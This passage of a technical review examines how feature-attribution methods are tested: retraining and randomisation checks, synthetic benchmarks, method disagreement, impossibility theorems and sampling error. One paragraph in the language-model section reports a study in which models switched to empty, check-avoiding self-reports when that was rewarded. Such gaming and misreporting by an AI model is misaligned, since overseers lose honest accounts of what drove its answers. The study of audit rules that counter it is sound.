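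However, retraining changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) explains that removing features without retraining tests one particular model, while ROAR tests a series of new ones and so gives more information about the dataset. In the copied-feature example, the faithful attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. If the tester deletes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model uses $x_2$ instead and is exactly as accurate, so the test wrongly rejects that attribution. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also carry much of the same information, so if accuracy falls only after many pixels are deleted, that doesn't prove the original network ignored the ones deleted earlier.

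*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the deleted pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the remove-and-retrain test is persistently biased in favour of blurry heatmaps. The CIFAR-10 results may reflect this bias, since one method caught up with the two best performers after the experimenters smoothed its maps.

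For tabular data there is a more recent experiment by Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, a paper from the credit company Credit Karma. It ran ROAR on two standard datasets, Adult Income (45,222 people, predicting high earnings) and Credit Card Default (30,000 clients), with five attribution methods and four random seeds. At each step it replaced between 5% and 50% of the features with their averages and trained a new neural network. The paper reports the area under the accuracy curve, which converts to an average accuracy over the whole range of removal:

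| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Average accuracy, best-scoring method | Average accuracy, worst-scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 81.5% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Credit Card Default | 77.4% | 74.9% | 76.7% |

A lower average is better here, because removing important features should hurt. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, but the figures fit at least as well with the test being hardly able to tell a good ranking from a bad one on these data. On Adult, removing the top 5% to 10% of features raised accuracy slightly for four of the five methods, to about 82%, probably because the new network relied on correlated features instead. On the credit data, about 22% of clients defaulted, so a rule that always predicts repayment would be right 78% of the time, more often than the full model. A random ranking would have served as a control.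 This matters because the original ROAR study, as *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* summarises it, found that many popular methods did no better than random.

Many auditors also cannot retrain the model. Katakam's tests on two datasets took 200 training runs and about seven hours on a high-end graphics processor. An outside auditor who can only query a vendor's model has no training data to alter, so any removal test she runs must be done without retraining.

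### Randomising the weights

A trained network holds everything it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a method that explains the network should therefore give different scores once those weights are random. They took trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photographs, and replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output end. After each step they compared the heatmap of scores with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

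Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the heatmaps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and a GradCAM variant built on it stayed the same even when every weight was random. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird in the example photograph remained visible.

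In recent work, whether an attribution method passes a randomisation test still depends on how similarity is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network to test SplitLRP, an attribution method. The maps before and after were practically identical by rank correlation (about 1.00), but their structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a heatmap with a cosine similarity of 0.963 to its original after randomisation, which suggests a clear failure, but the tenth of image patches ranked most important overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

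In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that random noise passes the test easily. If a method produces unrelated speckles for every network, its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common, so it gets a nearly perfect result on the usual similarity measure. A faithful map should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on the lake, and a correct attribution gives it a low score before and after. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, a standard image network, the maps still marked many of the same contours and still left out the lake and the grass.

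They also compared the weight test with a removal test that replaced patches of an image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on the weight test, where the model's weights are randomized, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients at finding the patches that changed the output. At least one of the two tests must be a poor guide to faithfulness, and the noise result is evidence mainly against the weight test.

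The choice of task also affects the test's result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even an untrained network's map may highlight it. They designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should rely on different parts of the image. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, as its maps for the trained network highlighted the correct object and differed visibly from those for the untrained network.

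*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, classifies the weight test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. This is fair for a method whose output is identical whatever the weights are, but too strong when the test measures degrees of similarity, because a faithful method can score worse than a noisy one. The test also provides little information for the tabular models in most credit audits. Kernel SHAP and LIME compute their scores from the model's outputs, so the scores change whenever randomisation changes those outputs, however badly the methods perform otherwise.

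### Models and data with known answers

The remaining approach is to build a case where the right answer is known and see whether the method finds it. Zhou and colleagues took two easily confused bird species from a dataset with 1,200 photographs per species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them. Then they added an artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness, to every image with a positive label. Any network that still predicted the labels well had to be using the artefact.

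Of 100 networks, 70 reached a test accuracy of over 95%. For these, almost all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, placing an average of 69% of the attribution there. A random heatmap would have placed about 40% there, because the altered region covered 40% of the image on average. The methods were generally better at showing that a network had seen a watermark than that it had relied on the absence of one. None of them reliably found faint artefacts, which are the ones people are most likely to miss.

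The coin flip is essential to this design. An earlier benchmark paired dogs and birds with matching backgrounds and treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so the background was only one possible correct attribution. Before developers explain a real model, Zhou and colleagues advise them to train similar models that must use a known feature and check that the planned method highlights it.

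Katakam's 2026 benchmark brings known answers to tabular data. It has three tasks, each with 5,000 records, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, weighted sums of five features determine the class. The sparse task uses five features in curved and multiplied forms, and the interaction task uses products of pairs from six features. The rest is noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each and measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true ones, averaged over the correctly classified test records:

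| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's own) | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

LIME is the clearest warning because it is the best of the established methods when the true function is a weighted sum of the features and the worst when features interact. An auditor of a real model doesn't know in advance which case applies. AGOP-IxG leads this table, but LIME was better at picking out the most important features in the linear task, and AGOP-IxG came last in the ROAR test on Adult. Katakam concludes that no method is best in every regime.

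There are three reasons not to read the table as a measure of faithfulness to the model. First, the "true" scores come from the formula that generated the data, while the methods were explaining a network. Second, the predicted class depends only on the differences between the three class scores, so a network can be perfectly accurate even if its class scores differ from the formula's. Third, for the two nonlinear tasks, the benchmark defines the true score as the input times the gradient of the generating formula, which is similar in form to Katakam's own method.

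SHAP gave 41% of its total score to the noise features in the sparse task and 50% in the interaction task. Some of that score may be correct, because the networks may well have been using those features. They had memorised noise, reaching 100% accuracy on training data that contained random label errors.

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. They used synthetic data with six relevant features and checked whether global rankings put exactly those six on top in 100 resampled versions of the data. Rankings by average absolute SHAP value rarely did, even on the more favourable of two datasets. On that dataset, two other global methods built on Shapley's formula, SAGE and Shapley effects, succeeded most of the time. Because the study compares the selected features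 to the data rather than to the models, an auditor can't conclude from it that SHAP misdescribed the XGBoost models.

To test faithfulness to the model itself, an auditor can apply the attribution method to a model that she can read, such as a scorecard, as if it were a black box. A feature that the model does not use should score zero, but there is no unique correct score for features that interact, as with the thirty joint points in the loan model. A benchmark must adopt a rule for dividing such points, and it will then reward methods that use the same rule. Because many earlier tabular benchmarks had only one global answer, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) proposes a reference that varies from record to record and comes from interventions on a known function, though the interventions must still be chosen.

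### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most minded when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, because they knew that LIME and SHAP use different scales. One data scientist described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one method's output and against it in another's.

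Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement also requires each shared feature to be in the same position. They applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients) to several models and datasets:

- On COMPAS, records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants when they explained a neural network.
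- On German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features, disagreement was generally stronger.
- On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.
- On photographs divided into segments, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. On individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, had 0.001.

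Some of the milder figures overstate how well the methods agree. For COMPAS, feature agreement compares each method's top five of seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. Suppose a linear model has a large weight on age and an applicant's age is exactly average. The gradient for age is large, because the output would change quickly if her age did, while the marginal Shapley value is zero, because her age doesn't move her prediction away from the average. Both values are correct. Two methods contradict each other only if they are meant to measure the same quantity, so an auditor can reduce the confusion by choosing that quantity in advance. For tree models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a current recommendation to use the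 marginal version of TreeSHAP by default and to discuss the conditional version where features are structurally linked.

Practitioners seem to settle conflicts in less principled ways. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and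 two suggested measuring fidelity. This sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but choosing by intuition is a serious fault in an audit because it makes plausibility the deciding test again.

Later studies have found disagreement in other settings, including the route-planning networks. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from satellite radar images, reports that a single method's results also shift when the user changes how it blanks out parts of the image.

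Although attribution methods commonly disagree, agreement between them is weak evidence of faithfulness, because they often share assumptions. In the loan example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree exactly, yet both understate the effect of removing the debt. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, which is unsurprising because both multiply an input by a gradient.

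*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can also deliberately make explanation methods agree more by controlling their disagreement during training. A model trained this way may actually be easier to explain, for example because it is closer to a weighted sum, but an auditor would have to show that separately. Agreement is most informative when the methods have different weaknesses, for example when a marginal SHAP ranking matches the result of changing each feature directly to several realistic values.

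### Language models

A language model's input has no fixed columns, so before scoring an attribution, an auditor has to decide whether a feature is a word, a sentence or a whole passage, and what to put in place of a missing one. The output is usually text, so she also needs a rule for when two answers count as different. Each of these choices is part of the reference that defines faithfulness.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, make the choices explicit. They divide an input into factors, such as the paragraphs given with a question or the numbers in a maths problem. The influence of factor $j$ is the probability that the model's answer changes when a random replacement takes its place:

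$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{P}_{v \sim \mathcal{P}_j}\bigl(M(x^{\setminus j,v}) \neq M(x)\bigr)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original answer, $v$ is a replacement drawn from a chosen set $\mathcal{P}_j$, and $x^{\setminus j,v}$ is the input with that replacement. In the worked example, a model must say which of two candidates is more likely to get a job that demands punctuality. One is a White man who arrives on time, and the other is a Black woman with more experience who arrives five minutes late. The model picks the man. Changing his race and gender does not change the answer, so identity gets an influence of 0. Deleting the demand for punctuality changes the answer, so that demand gets an influence of 1.

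The zero is correct by this definition, but it does not rule out discrimination. Punctuality may have settled this case so firmly that identity could not change the outcome, and identity could still decide a case in which both candidates arrive on time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing one factor at a time misses such interactions. If two passages contain the same fact, both also get zero, because removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. Shapley values would handle this, but ten passages have 1,024 coalitions, and each requires at least one call to the model. Zhang and colleagues use only three replacements per factor by default, so each estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

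Language models, unlike credit models, can also report their own attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues asked models how much each factor had influenced the answer and studied which ways of checking those reports reward honesty. If the auditor mostly checks the factors that the model reports as important, a model that aims to be rewarded does better by reporting that nothing mattered, since that avoids the checks. They propose reserving some checks for factors regardless of what the model reported. Five commercial models switched almost completely between truthful and empty reports when the experimenters spelled out the rewards. This shows that the models can follow stated incentives, not that they hide influences in ordinary use.

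*TabSHAP* (2026) adapts Shapley values to language models that make predictions from tabular records written as text. It uses an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on datasets such as Adult Income. It samples at most 800 coalitions of features, although Adult's 14 features have 16,384 possible coalitions. It then compares its scores with TreeSHAP scores for an XGBoost model, which it treats as a "proxy ground truth". Because the two models may rely on different features, neither a match nor a mismatch between the rankings establishes whether the method is faithful to the language model.

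A better test uses cases where the correct attribution is known, and such cases can be built for text. Zhou and colleagues assigned labels to beer reviews at random, then changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a". Their network, much smaller than today's language models, classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet its attention weights, which people often read as a measure of importance, gave the articles an average of 10.3% of the total over 11 training runs, little more than the articles' 7.9% share of the words. An auditor who cannot retrain a vendor's language model can instead put an invented fact in only one passage of the prompt and ask about it. If the model answers correctly, a faithful attribution has to credit that passage.

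## What an attribution allows an auditor to conclude about a model

Even when an auditor has settled on a value function and background data, and the software computes the attribution exactly, the result can leave her question unanswered. Her questions are mostly about outputs she has not seen, such as whether more debt would raise an applicant's risk score, or whether the score would change at all if the applicant were older. Two groups of researchers have each proved that, for flexible models, an exact attribution may not help answer such questions at all.

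### A model with one feature

Suppose a model has a single input $x$ and outputs $x$, with background data spread evenly from −1 to 1. The average output is 0. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the average, which is $x$. At $x = 0$ the Shapley value is 0, although any change in $x$ changes the output. If the model outputs $-x$ instead, the Shapley value at $x = -0.5$ is +0.5, although raising $x$ lowers the output.

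Both scores correctly measure how far the output is from the average, but the auditor wants to know how the output changes when $x$ does. Integrated Gradients, averaged over the same background, would give the same scores, because any method that satisfies completeness (the scores sum to the output minus the average output) must assign a lone feature the whole difference.

The score also depends on how the model behaves far from the record being explained. Each of the four models below takes an input between −1 and 1, follows a simple formula from −0.1 to 0.3, and outputs a constant elsewhere. The record to explain is $x = 0.1$, and the background is the same as before.

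| Output for inputs from −0.1 to 0.3 | Output for all other inputs | Average output | Shapley value at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $x$ | −1.15 | −0.9 | 1 |
| $-x$ | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| $-x$ | −1.35 | −1.1 | 1 |

The two models that output $x$ near the record get different scores, 0 and 1. A score of 1 can also occur whether the output rises or falls with $x$. An auditor who sees only the score therefore cannot tell which of these models she has.

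### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same thing happens with any number of features, under four premises:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule meet both conditions.
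- The auditor cannot rule out a rich class of models. The class has to include models that behave near the record in the ways she is asking about and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can reproduce such functions exactly.
- Some background data lies outside the neighbourhood that her question concerns. If she is asking about debts within £1,000 of the applicant's, one background record with a debt further away is enough.
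- Her question is a choice between two behaviours in that neighbourhood, for example "the output does not change with debt" and "the output rises with debt".

The theorem treats this choice as a hypothesis test. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be all the models that ignore debt in the neighbourhood and $\mathcal{F}_1$ all those whose output rises with it in a specified way. The auditor may use any rule $h$ that turns the scores $\Phi(f)$ into a probability of declaring that the model responds to debt. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all the models that ignore debt, that the rule clears them. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the models that respond, that the rule flags them:

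$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

A perfect rule would score 1 on both measures, but under the four premises the two cannot add up to more than 1. Flipping a coin already gives 0.5 and 0.5, and flagging every model gives 0 and 1, so no rule based on the attribution scores is guaranteed to beat a guess.

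The proof extends the construction in the table. For any behaviour near the record and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and gets that number as its score. So a model that ignores debt and a model that responds to it can have the same score. The rule flags both with the same probability $r$, so it correctly clears the first with probability $1 - r$ and correctly flags the second with probability $r$. These probabilities add up to 1. If a model has fifty inputs but responds to only one, linearity gives the other forty-nine a score of zero, and completeness determines the score of the input it responds to. All complete and linear methods therefore give these models the same scores, so running both SHAP and Integrated Gradients doesn't help an auditor distinguish them.

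The theorem's premises also exclude some methods, models and features. The conditional rule is not linear when features are correlated, since it gave 0.25 to the copied feature that the model never uses. LIME and plain gradients are not complete. Linear models are too simple for the theorem, and their scores do reveal their weights, except for a feature whose value is exactly average. The theorem doesn't cover features with only two values, like the missed payment in the loan example, because they have no nearby values. However, Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature model shows that a decisive yes/no feature can also get a zero.

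This last limit affects the paper's main example. In a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. Bilodeau and colleagues object that a score near zero does not support that conclusion. They are right in general, but the theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it.

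Moving all the background data into the neighbourhood would remove the need for the third premise, but an auditor still could not answer the question from the score. For example, if the model outputs $x$ and the background is spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, the score at $x = 0$ is still 0.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) helps explain why the background matters. It shows that eight popular methods, including Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple approximation to the model. The methods differ in how they measure the approximation's error and in the neighbourhood over which they fit it. SHAP's neighbourhood extends to wherever the background records are, so an auditor who uses it to study a small change gets an average over large ones. A plain gradient uses no background and correctly indicates whether the output responds to a small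 enough change, but how small depends on the model.

### The experiments on eight datasets

The theorem leaves open whether training produces models on which attributions work well. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing). For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test records.

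The researchers tested whether attribution scores could answer two questions about a network: whether its output was higher on average when a feature went up than when it went down, and whether its output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. To find the correct answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of each record, varying only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tried to predict those answers from the scores of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, using 40 different cutoffs.

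SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The other three methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images all five performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, so a gradient better represents how the network behaves near the input.

The experiments on direction were harder on SHAP than they needed to be, because the experimenters read a high positive score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. They say published studies use the scores this way. But in a linear model the score is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so when the feature is below average the score has the opposite sign to the weight. Dividing the score by that distance recovers the weight exactly. Integrated Gradients did better with a baseline of minimum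 values than with a baseline of averages, and a likely reason is that no one is below the minimum. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against reading direction straight from the sign, but weaker evidence against dividing by the distance first. The theorem covers both methods, because it applies to any rule for reading the scores. None of the models was a tree ensemble, the kind that lenders use most with SHAP.

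### Querying the model directly

An auditor could compute the answer key used in these experiments instead of relying on attributions. For a record with ten features, the key took 200 runs of the network. The SHAP scores for the same record took up to 50,000 runs (500 sampled coalitions times 100 background records) and predicted the key poorly.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of testing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output responds to a feature within a window of size $\delta$, and only changes of at least $\varepsilon$ matter to her. She also needs a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. She then tries $n$ random values of the feature in the window and keeps everything else fixed. If the model does not respond, no query will ever show a change, so the specificity is 1. If it does respond, the output cannot jump up and back instantly, so it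 must differ from its original value over a stretch of the window, and each query has a minimum chance of landing there:

$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% window and a 1% change in output, each query has a 40% chance, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels in which a watermark might appear, the chance per query falls to $0.4^{10}$, about one in ten thousand. According to the paper, a sensitivity above 90% then takes roughly 20,000 runs. By the same arithmetic, twenty features would take about 200 million. Direct querying is practical for a specific question about one or two features, but it cannot be used to search a whole model for unexpected behaviour.

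One changed output proves that the model uses the feature, while a series of unchanged outputs gives only probabilistic evidence that it does not. The strength of that evidence depends on $L$, which the auditor may not know. $L$ does not exist for tree models, because their outputs jump, but those outputs can change only at the values where the trees split. With the model file, an auditor can list every split on debt, run the model once in each gap between them, and get a complete answer for that applicant. An auditor who can only query a vendor's system cannot do this.

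Queries, like the marginal rule, can create impossible records, so an auditor who changes an applicant's debt also has to recalculate any ratio based on it. A query shows only what the model would output, not whether the applicant could change one thing without changing others.

### Explanations that narrow down the possible models

The question tested in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is fixed in advance. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the prediction itself. The results described here come from the paper's September 2025 version.

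The auditor starts with a class of models she considers possible, for example all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. She learns the model's output for one record and discards every candidate that gives that record a different output. Then she sees the explanation and discards every remaining candidate that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if this last step makes the set of candidates less complex, not just smaller.

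Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit pure noise. They draw $n$ records, give each a sign $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and see how closely the best model in the set can match those signs. The average over many draws is the Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

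If the candidate models consistent with an explanation can still fit random noise as well as the original set of candidates could, the explanation has not narrowed down what the audited model does on other records.

Plain gradients on three-level decision trees show why ruling out some candidates is not enough. The gradient is zero at nearly every record. A zero gradient rules out the trees that split exactly at the applicant's values, but the remaining trees can do everything the original set could. The definition also separates information from faithfulness, since an "explanation" that repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless.

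With the marginal rule, whether SHAP scores are informative depends on the class of models. If the class contains all decision trees of any depth and the features are continuous, the scores are never informative, whatever the record, the model or the number $n$. Under this rule, an applicant's scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for records that share at least one exact value with her. Suppose 1,000 other applicants each differ from her in income, debt and every other value. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a separate tiny box and give them any output without changing her scores, so the auditor can't use her scores to exclude any pattern of decisions for those 1,000 people.

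If the class contains only trees up to some fixed depth $K$, the scores are informative once $n$ is large enough, because such a tree has at most $2^K$ end points and cannot give everyone their own box. But the proof uses the scores only to recover the model's average output, by subtracting their sum from the applicant's output. An auditor could get this average without any attribution by running the model on the background data. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the division of points among features is useful to her. The proof also needs a sample of at least $2^K$ records, which is 8 for a depth of three but more than a million for a depth of twenty.

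SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in generalised additive models, which add up one function per feature. Yet if the functions can have any number of steps, the scores are still not informative, because they give each function's height at a single point and do not constrain it elsewhere. This applies to gradient boosting with one-split trees, since a sum of such trees is a generalised additive model. Shallow trees are therefore not enough to make SHAP informative if their number is unlimited. Real boosting models have a fixed number of trees, often several hundred, and the theorems do not settle how much SHAP reveals about them.

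The proof for deep trees also fails when people share exact values, as they do with yes/no features or a count of missed payments. However, Günther and colleagues have an example that works with coarse values and closely resembles the copied feature. In this example, two features are always equal, the model's output is constant within each cell of a known grid, and the auditor already knows the average output. SHAP is not informative here either, because the scores depend partly on the model's outputs for impossible records, which a modeller can change without affecting any real applicant.

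### Objections to the theorems

The most obvious objection to the impossibility theorem is that it is a worst-case result. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all the models in the class, so a rule that works on 999 models out of 1,000 is scored only on the one where it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that significance tests meet the same standard, since they have to keep their error rate for every model that fits the null hypothesis. This standard seems right for auditing a vendor with something to hide, who may be supplying a model on which the rule fails, but it is stricter than a developer needs when she checks her own work.

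They also prove an average-case result for a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable backgrounds, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ is wrong about whether the output rises or falls there for between a quarter and a half of the family. For example, if $n = 2$ and the background values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score at $x = 1$ is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. An auditor who ignored the scores and always answered "the output falls" would be wrong about 31% of the time, so the scores barely help. The family is artificial, though, and the experiments with trained networks are better evidence about practice.

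Real models are not arbitrary, which is a good reason not to treat the theorems as estimates of how often attributions mislead. A lender's model, for example, has to predict defaults reasonably well, which excludes most of the strange functions in the proofs. But accuracy constrains a model only where there are data, and the marginal rule also uses the model's outputs where there are none. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that their theorem still holds when the models are smooth, with a limit on how fast every model's output can change, which is the same condition that makes direct querying work.

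The strongest objection is that auditors often know more about the model class. Günther and colleagues account for this in their definition, where the starting class represents whatever the auditor already knows. If the auditor knows the model is linear, one gradient and the output at the same input determine the whole model. But extra knowledge can also make the attribution unnecessary. If a lender builds its model so that the risk score can never fall as debt rises, the auditor knows the direction of debt's effect before she sees any attributions.

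An auditor may also have scores for thousands of people, not just one. In the one-feature model that outputs $x$, the scores at 0 and 0.2 are 0 and 0.2, and their difference is exactly how much the output changes between those points. The same is true of each feature in any additive model. But she can't be certain from the scores how the output behaves between those points, which is why Günther and colleagues maintain that any number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative. They leave it to future work to measure how much information a set of informative explanations provides together.

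It is also disputed whether a local attribution should be judged by what it reveals about other records, since it might only need to account for one decision. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods themselves probe the model on other records, so the attribution scores inevitably depend on its behaviour there, and that nobody can judge an explanation method from isolated cases. Their argument is strong for auditors, who usually want to generalise. It is weaker when the only claim is that an applicant scored 60 points against an average of 0 and that a stated rule assigns 25 of those points to debt, because that claim is true whatever the model does elsewhere.

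### Adding what the scores leave out

Günther and colleagues see two ways to make explanations informative. The developer can disclose properties of the model, such as the depth of a tree or a limit on how fast its output changes, or can specify a region around each explanation in which the explanation stays nearly the same. Without either, they doubt that local post-hoc explanations are suitable for audits or the purposes of the EU AI Act.

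Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that SHAP scores become informative if they come with a region around the record and a tolerance for each feature, such that no score in the region differs from the record's by more than its tolerance. The region must contain a non-negligible share of the population, and the tolerances must be small. Because of completeness, if there are ten features with a tolerance of 0.01 each, the output anywhere in the region is within 0.1 of the record's output, so the auditor learns something definite about other people in the region.

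Their main example is a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a score of −0.22 for age, and a plot of many patients' age scores against their ages rises to about zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if she were ten years older. Günther and colleagues show that this would be wrong for one patient. Among the 50 patients most similar to her, the score for age seems to rise with age, but the predicted risk falls when the researchers change only her age and rerun the model. The scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and the plot for age leaves those changes out. The plot shows exactly how the prediction changes only if the model is additive.

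The model's provider supplies a short document, the explanation card, with each explanation. For SHAP, the card shows the scores of the 50 most similar patients and a curve fitted to them. The provider also varies each of these patients' ages directly and adds two lines showing the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the plot as she naturally would if the lines are close to the curve, but not if they are far from it. The useful information therefore comes from querying the model directly, and an auditor who has the two lines could leave out the SHAP scores and lose little.

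A related theorem shows that the model is nearly additive within the region if each feature's score varies little once that feature's value is known. If the variance that remains in each score is at most $\varepsilon$, an additive model fits the real one with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features the bound is $400\varepsilon$, so on a typical credit model the remaining variance would have to be very small for the guarantee to be useful.

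Günther and colleagues also consider the objection that a bank would hardly use a model that behaves so oddly. They answer that the person receiving the explanation cannot assume this, and that a card would reveal such behaviour. One of their cards, from a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant without savings to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount will also work, as long as she does not open a checking account, and warns that other changes, such as a new job, might alter the decision.

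## Sampling error when an attribution is computed twice

The theorems about what an attribution can reveal assume exact scores, but for most models, software only estimates the scores from a random sample. An auditor who reruns a lender's own code on the same model and applicant will therefore usually get slightly different scores, and sometimes a different leading factor. The size of these differences depends on how the software draws its sample.

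### Why software estimates the scores

Computing exact Shapley values for $d$ features requires the model's average output for each of the $2^d$ coalitions of features. Under the marginal rule, each average takes one model run per background record. With 100 background records, that is 102,400 runs per applicant for ten features and about 105 million for twenty.

Computing exact scores for an arbitrary model requires its output for every coalition, because the output for one coalition need not have any relation to the outputs for the others. With 20 features, a model could behave like a plain sum on all but one of the roughly one million coalitions, and an auditor who skipped that one would get slightly wrong scores. The error would usually be small, which is why estimation works. In the formula for one feature's score, a single coalition of ten other features has a weight of about 1 in 1.8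 million.

Permutation sampling follows the definition most directly. The software puts the features in a random order, adds them one at a time, and notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins the ones before it. After $M$ random orders it takes the average:

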